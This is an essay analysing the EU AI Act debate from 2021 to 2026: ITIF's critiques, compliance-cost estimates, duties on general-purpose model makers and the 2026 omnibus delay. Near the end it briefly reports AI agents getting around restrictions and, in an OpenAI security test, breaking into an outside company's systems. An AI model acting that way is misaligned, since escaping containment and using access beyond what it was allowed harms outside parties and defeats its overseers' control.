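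The Center held a panel on the proposal on September 13, 2022. *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Omaar, 2022) announced speakers from DeepMind, Hugging Face, the AI company Conjecture and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, along with Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss. According to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the speakers generally agreed that the definition was too broad and vague. Zenner worried that anyone who contributed to an open-source model would be legally responsible for its effects. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face suggested classifying systems by use.

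Solaiman agreed on the definition but later joined AI researchers in a brief that opposed exempting the original model developers from duties. The Mozilla Foundation announced the brief in *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

In early 2023, ChatGPT prompted members of the European Parliament to consider adding AI systems that generate complex text to the high-risk list. The Commission's 108-page proposal had mentioned "chatbot" once, Coulter and Mukherjee reported for Reuters in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. Grady (2023), in *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage*, responded that the risk of a chatbot depends on its use, since made-up text is harmless in a novel but a problem in a scientific journal. He said the amendment would also cover the writing assistant Grammarly and the programming tool GitHub Copilot. He argued that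 legislators should instead deal with misinformation through existing laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

The European Conservative reported that others, mostly center-right MEPs, shared his objection to this amendment, and that Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute also disliked singling out text generators, though he wanted to regulate other general-purpose systems too. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a direct reply to Grady, also raised concerns about treating every chatbot as high-risk but urged readers to wait for the legislative text. In June, Parliament voted for duties on the makers of foundation models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, as the Berkman Klein Center's *EU AI Act* (2023) recounts.

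Castro had joined the argument in May with *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023). The paper describes a cycle in which activists, threatened industries and journalists spread fear of a new technology, politicians take up that fear, and it fades once people use the technology themselves. It traces this cycle through printed books, recorded sound and film. In the 1920s, for example, newspapers blamed jazz for suicides and murder. Grady and Castro accepted that generative AI raised some legitimate concerns, such as deepfakes and intellectual property, but wanted lawmakers to "hit pause" on laws aimed directly at it until the panic was over. In ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), Castro advised policymakers to "remain calm."

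The history is a good reason to distrust alarming headlines, but it makes a poor rule for legislators. If they wait for fear of a technology to fade, they may wait forever when the technology is harmful, and when it is harmless they will no longer need a law. Grady and Castro's cases include more intervention than their introduction suggests. They write that policymakers of the past were unlikely to do much to restrict new media, but later describe British authorities censoring and banning films. Musicians' fear of records subsided after their union had stopped its members from recording and, following a Senate hearing, won royalties for them, which looks more like the settlement of a real grievance than a passing panic.

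### The case for duties on model makers

At an event summarized in SME Europe's *AI Regulation and its Impact on SMEs*, Commission official Irina Orssich justified including general-purpose AI in the Act on the grounds that the companies using such systems may be unable to comply with the high-risk rules. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued that the draft's risk-based approach was too limited for systems like ChatGPT.

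Hacker argued on economic grounds that if the law exempts models, each company that builds on one must deal with its flaws separately, and "fixing the error in the deployment a thousand times" costs more than fixing it once at the source. He also found the agreed duties too weak. All general-purpose models would face transparency and copyright rules, with an exemption for some open-source models, but only models trained with more than 10^25 operations would by default have to be tested for systemic risks. He wanted that threshold lowered to 10^24.

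He also cited an estimate of what stricter duties would cost. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) was the work of a nonprofit that favored binding rules, and used Parliament's June text, the most demanding version under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the costs were:

- €362,500 for five extra employees testing the model for three months, at San Francisco salaries;
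- about €101,000 for outside evaluation;
- €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

This comes to about €824,000, or 1.34 percent of a roughly €61 million investment. The share is 0.22 percent for a model the size of GPT-4 and 0.07 percent for one trained with 10^26 operations.

The percentages are probably too low for smaller companies. More than two-thirds of the €61 million is staff costs, which The Future Society derived from half of OpenAI's payroll and applied to models of every size. Without staff costs, the compliance share would be about 4 percent. The investment also includes chips that a company could reuse for its next model. But even several times 1.34 percent is far below the 17 percent Mueller had used for an ordinary AI system, because much of the compliance work costs about the same however expensive the model is.

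The low cost of duties on models doesn't show whether they would prevent harm. Suppose a company builds grading software on someone else's language model. Only the model's maker can document what the model was trained on, and the maker can also test whether it undervalues essays in certain dialects. But the maker can't know that a school will use the software to decide who passes the year. The Center was right that such risks depend on how a model is used, but regulating only its use leaves the software company responsible for flaws it may have no way to find.

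### Castro's statement on the deal

Castro responded on the night of the political agreement. In ITIF's *The EU’s AI Act Is Premature* (2023), dated December 8, he said lawmakers should have "hit pause on any legislation" until they better understood what they were regulating. In May he had asked for a pause only on laws aimed at generative AI. He thought badly conceived legislation was at least as likely to have unintended consequences as badly conceived technology, and that "fixing technology is usually much easier than fixing bad laws." Existing laws already applied to AI, he added, and it was too early to know which new ones it might need. He urged the EU to win "the innovation race, not the regulation race" and to reread the tale of the tortoise and the hare. (The EU had by then been negotiating for more than two and a half years.)

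His comparison between laws and technology has some merit. A company can update its grading software overnight, while a change to an EU law needs the agreement of Parliament and the Council. According to an article in Lawfare, early laws written for a specific technology tend to be brittle, and models outgrow thresholds based on computing power. The EU did amend the AI Act in June 2026, but it took seven months from the Commission's proposal.

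The comparison works less well once people have downloaded a model. Hacker pointed out that they can easily remove its safety layers, and the developer can't take the copies back. An update doesn't help a student who has already lost a university place. Some parts of the Act are also easier to change than Castro's remark implies. Hacker wanted the Commission to lower the computing threshold by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. In 2021, the Center had worried that regulation would be too easy to extend, and Barczentewicz and Mueller complained that the Commission could use such acts to expand the high-risk list.

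Industry associations were also unhappy with the deal, but they accepted that there would be a law. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) objected to the duties on developers of cutting-edge models. It welcomed a new provision that let developers show a system was not high-risk, and praised the "sensible risk-based approach" of the Commission's original proposal. The Center had attacked that proposal from the start. DIGITALEUROPE's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) was closer to the Center's position on foundation models. The association's director, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, wanted rules based on "the uses of AI, not the technology itself." The association still thought the Act could help AI in Europe "if done right."

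CCIA's members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, according to Meyer. Castro took a harder line than this trade association, which represents some of ITIF's donors, so he is less likely to have been simply repeating their position.

### The demands and the final text

| Issue | What the Center asked for | What the 2024 Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Only machine learning that humans can't interpret | Systems that infer how to generate outputs, excluding those that only execute rules defined by people |
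| High-risk exemptions | Rules for specific, identifiable risks instead of whole sectors | The list of areas remains, but providers can show that a system is not high-risk |
| Sandboxes | Power to suspend rules, equal access for large and foreign companies | Every member state must provide a sandbox, small companies get priority, and there is no general power to suspend the rules |
| General-purpose models | Regulation of uses, with no special duties on models | Transparency and copyright duties, plus risk assessment and incident reporting for models with systemic risk |

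The Center did best on the definition and the high-risk exemptions, where it got part of what it wanted. The Act fixed one of Grady's complaints about sandboxes by making them compulsory, as The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes. The Act also permits tests in real-world conditions under a plan agreed with the authorities, in a provision that Nabil quotes. The Center lost on general-purpose models, although the final high-risk list has no separate category for chatbots.

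These matches don't show that the Center influenced the text, since CCIA welcomed the same exemption and center-right MEPs opposed the same chatbot amendment. The Center did have access to people working on the law, though that isn't evidence that anyone changed it at the Center's request. Kilian Gross, one of the Commission draft's lead authors, spoke at a Center event in 2021 (Mueller, *What’s Next on the EU’s Proposed AI Law?*, 2021), and Zenner joined the panel the following year.

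Mueller submitted formal feedback on the draft in August 2021. The Center for Data Innovation's publication lists for July to early November 2022 and late January to mid-September 2023 include no further filing on the Act and no testimony by Castro or his staff. In June 2023, Castro and his colleague Kir Nuthi filed comments on foundation models, but with the British competition authority.

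## The Act in force and the decision to delay it, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act's bans took effect first, in February 2025, followed by its duties on makers of general-purpose models that August. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for listed uses such as grading and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year.

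### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The Act requires grading software to be accurate but doesn't specify how providers should measure accuracy. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. They are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, the provider has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

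The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The first standard came out that month and covers quality management systems, the requirement behind Mueller's figure of €400,000 for a small business. The others were still in development.

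Many national governments also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the Act, as the head of an association of testing companies told Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Without those authorities, governments couldn't approve the outside companies that carry out conformity assessments.

The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on November 19, 2025. Under its plan, the high-risk rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, or twelve months after for AI in products, and no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, that the Council and the Parliament's committees preferred to drop the confirmation requirement and use only the final deadlines.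 Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules will then apply even if the remaining standards are not ready.

Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. The European Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, as Fazlioglu notes in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

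| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Eight bans, including social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
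| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, originally due August 2, 2026 |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, originally due August 2, 2027 |

The omnibus delayed the rules covered in Mueller's cost report, but not the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2, 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Center had opposed special duties on models in 2023.

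### The Center's response

The Center had been asking for changes before the Commission proposed any. In April 2025 the Commission presented its AI Continent Action Plan, which promised more computing power, better data and training in AI skills. In *EU’s AI Ambitions Take a Step Forward, but Regulatory Reform Must Follow*, Bhatti called the plan "a long-overdue course correction" but said it would be "just window dressing" unless the EU also removed regulatory obstacles. She wanted the EU to simplify both the AI Act and the GDPR.

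Bhatti responded to the November omnibus proposal in *Until Europe Admits Its Regulatory Mistakes*. She welcomed the delay but said the Commission was treating faulty rules as mere "implementation challenges." She argued that late enforcement and narrow exemptions would "kick the can down the road." The Center does not appear to have issued a similar statement on the May 2026 deal or its adoption in June.

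The missing standards are consistent with both Bhatti's diagnosis and the Commission's. The Commission saw them as an unfinished part of a sound law. A critic could reply that a law was badly designed if companies needed standards that nobody could write in time. But Bhatti doesn't say in her short statement which high-risk duties the EU should remove, and more time could allow the standards to be finished without solving the problem she had in mind.

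Bhatti also complained that the heaviest burdens remained on large companies. In 2021 Mueller had emphasized the burden on small ones, saying a small business might lose 40 percent of its profit. Both complaints can be true, since the Act gives some relief only to small companies, but a fixed cost still takes a bigger share of their profit. The omnibus extended some of that relief to somewhat larger companies, so it did little for the large ones.

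Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar with no link to the Center, reached a similar verdict in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). Raposo considered the Act overregulated and called the changes "more cosmetic than real." That is a little too harsh on the final text. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI in a product no longer counts as a safety component if it only adds convenience or improves performance, which should keep some products out of the high-risk category. The Commission can also switch off individual AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal protection.

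### Objections from industry and from rights groups

In *AI Act delay is not enough* (February 2026), DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to pass the postponement quickly as a separate law and debate deeper reform without a deadline. It feared that lawmakers would otherwise reject useful amendments to save time, leaving the Act's flaws in place for years.

As the Act stood, the maker of an AI-based medical device had to comply with both medical device law and the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's main demand was for the Commission to write any necessary AI requirements into the product laws instead. The power to switch off overlapping duties partly meets this demand, but lawmakers kept the delay and the other amendments in one package. CCIA was also disappointed and complained of "minimal improvements."

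Rights groups objected to the delay itself. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing. Until December 2027, schools can also use grading software whose maker hasn't met the high-risk requirements.

The civil liberties group Liberties also defended the public register. A provider may decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, but it must register that decision. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty. In *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*, Naranjo and Day argued that journalists and researchers need the register to check such decisions, and they were relieved that the deal mostly saved it. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that classifies its own product has an interest in finding that it is not high-risk.

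They also criticized the Commission for proposing the changes without an impact assessment. According to Niestadt, the Commission had called the amendments technical. *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, found that the Commission's wider effort to cut digital rules lacked a rigorous analysis of its effects. The EU again had little good evidence on what the Act would cost, four years after the dispute over Mueller's numbers.

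### The 2021 forecast against events

Mueller predicted compliance costs for 2021 to 2025, including €10.9 billion for 2025. No provider had to meet a high-risk requirement during those years, so the costs could not have arisen as he described.

It would be unfair to criticize Mueller much for the dates, since he couldn't have known that negotiations would last until December 2023, and Renda and colleagues had also assumed an earlier start. The delay only postpones the costs, and Europe will probably have more AI systems by then. But the €31 billion total would be wrong whatever the start date, because Mueller applied the high-risk requirements to all AI spending.

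The Act did cost companies something in 2025. From February, every provider and deployer had to make sure its staff understood AI well enough to work with it. The Commission estimated that replacing this duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, about 2 percent of Mueller's €10.9 billion figure, which didn't include the duty.

A defender of the forecast could reply that companies prepare for a law before it applies, by hiring lawyers, documenting their systems and dropping projects that look too expensive. Some of this certainly happened. According to the omnibus, the missing standards and authorities had made the burden "heavier than expected," and Niestadt reports that the Commission conceded that some of its original cost estimates might be too low.

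The most specific evidence is an industry example from Bonefeld-Dahl, who describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up the project after looking at what the Act would require. She doesn't name the company or say how much the camera would have saved.

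In DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025), an IT consultancy abandons a tool for screening job applicants because of a conflict between the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI Act would require the company to test the tool for bias using data such as ethnicity, while the GDPR would require each applicant's consent to use those data. But the 2024 Act already contained an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose under strict safeguards. The exception is narrow, and a company preparing early may have doubted whether it applied yet. The omnibus addresses that doubt by allowing such tests before the high-risk rules apply.

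The same brief cites an October 2024 survey of 109 DIGITALEUROPE members, which found that their overall compliance costs had risen 13 percent in five years. That figure covers every law the companies had to follow, so it doesn't show how much of the cost came from preparing for the AI Act.

Preparation could not plausibly have cost €31 billion, because even full compliance for all five years came to only €3.1 billion at the 10 percent share that Renda and colleagues assumed.

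Abandoned projects can't account for the difference, because the Center for Data Innovation said in its 2021 press release that the €31 billion excluded the cost of forgone investment. They fall under Mueller's other prediction, that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. That prediction is much harder to test because nobody can observe what companies would have invested without the Act.

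Grady wrote in the Center for Data Innovation's *Europe Should Double Down on Its Open-Source AI Bet* in September 2026 that Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States roughly 75 percent. He partly blamed regulation. But Castro had already ranked the EU behind the United States and China before there was a draft Act, so Europe's lag alone doesn't show what the law did. A better test would compare investment in high-risk products, such as hiring software, with investment in AI that the Act doesn't regulate, before and after 2021.

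### Newer cost figures

The €3.3 billion a year that Bonefeld-Dahl cites comes from DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 brief, which relies on the 2021 support study rather than a new measurement. The figure depends on the assumption that the Act covers 10 percent of AI products, which Mueller called arbitrary. It is still less than a third of Mueller's €10.9 billion.

The brief doesn't show how it derives €3.3 billion from the study. The study's forecast for 2025 gives about €1.1 billion at a 10 percent share, or roughly €2 billion if an outside body also assesses every system. The €3.3 billion figure presumably includes other costs or comes from a different forecast.

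In DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), dozens of associations wrote that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could face initial costs of €319,000, or €600,000 "when including certification and staff costs." The €319,000 figure is the support study's estimate for a business with 50 employees. The associations wrongly attribute it to the Commission's impact assessment, as Mueller did in 2021.

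The €600,000 figure is based on a March 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It includes about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, more than €200,000 for outside certification, and 10 to 20 percent of managers' time. These are real costs, and the support study probably underestimated some of them.

The total is hard to interpret, though. In a note to her article, Bonefeld-Dahl puts yearly operating costs at €300,000, certification at over €200,000 and staff at €100,000. These add up to €600,000, but the €300,000 may already be the sum of the other two. At least part of the total recurs every year, yet she calls it an initial cost and adds a further cost of up to €150,000 a year.

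According to the joint statement, such costs would reduce profits by 30 to 40 percent. For a company with a profit of €1 million, as in Mueller's example, €319,000 would be 32 percent and €600,000 would be 60 percent. The 30 to 40 percent range fits the 2021 figures better than the new one, unless the associations assumed a more profitable company.

The Commission expected the omnibus to save far less than Mueller estimated the Act would cost. It put the savings at up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, about half from replacing the staff training duty. The later dates for the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million. If those rules cost €10.9 billion a year, postponing them should save much more than €204 million. The comparison is rough, since administrative costs leave out much of the engineering work, and lawmakers kept a softer version of the training duty.

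Mueller's total is still in circulation. The headline of Bonefeld-Dahl's March 13, 2026 article in The Parliament Magazine puts the cost to Europe's innovators at €31 billion, but that number doesn't appear in the text. At her own figure of €3.3 billion a year, costs would take more than nine years to reach it. The text does repeat Mueller's percentages for lost profit and investment, so the headline almost certainly uses his 2021 estimate. An editor may have added it. The article doesn't give a source for the total or explain that it was a forecast for 2021 to 2025.

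### From European costs to American ones

ITIF has most recently turned to the Act's effect on American companies. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, argues that they will bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs because they supply most of Europe's general-purpose models and many of its high-risk systems. This would leave them less money to compete with China, whose companies sell little AI in Europe. Castro, who had become ITIF's president four months earlier, did not write the article.

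She is probably right that the burden falls mainly on American companies, since by her figures American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. But they bear it because they have the customers, and a Chinese company that won those customers would face the same rules. She also counts high-risk systems among the main sources of the burden, but when she wrote in September 2026, the rules for them were still more than 14 months from taking effect.

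Much of her case rests on fines, which can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Her example is Microsoft, with annual revenue of $281.7 billion and about $13 billion from AI. Seven percent of its revenue would be almost $20 billion, more than its whole AI business brings in. But that ceiling applies only to banned practices. The ceiling for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent, or about $8.5 billion for Microsoft. That is still a huge sum, but a company that follows the rules doesn't pay it, so it is a poor measure of the cost of compliance.

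Castro's own recent writing is mostly about American policy. In May 2025 the Financial Times quoted him in a commentary that ITIF lists as *US AI Laws Risk Becoming More ‘European’ Than Europe’s* (2025), about who should regulate AI in the United States. The newspaper wrote the title, which uses Europe as a warning, as Castro had done in 2018.

That December he argued in The Dispatch against banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he preferred oversight "such as incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems." The AI Act requires versions of both. High-risk systems must undergo checks called conformity assessments, and makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. Castro may still object to how many systems the Act covers and to checks before a product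 goes on sale, but he therefore can't be objecting to such oversight itself.

On September 16, 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the Center for Data Innovation published Castro's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. Castro wrote that there was no empirical basis for estimating the probability of extinction, and he opposed a government-imposed slowdown. He supported better containment and monitoring, as well as testing for dangerous capabilities, partly because more capable AI could help researchers find weaknesses.

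This is an argument against a pause, which the AI Act doesn't impose. It is less useful against the Act's duties on powerful models, which require some of the testing he recommends. Castro acknowledged that AI agents had found ways around restrictions, but described these as cases in "controlled environments." Two months earlier, according to the independent evaluator METR, agents in an OpenAI security test had broken into Hugging Face, an outside company. In 2021, Mueller had asked the EU to regulate based on observed harms. By that standard, the case for rules on powerful models was stronger in 2026 than when Castro called the Act premature.
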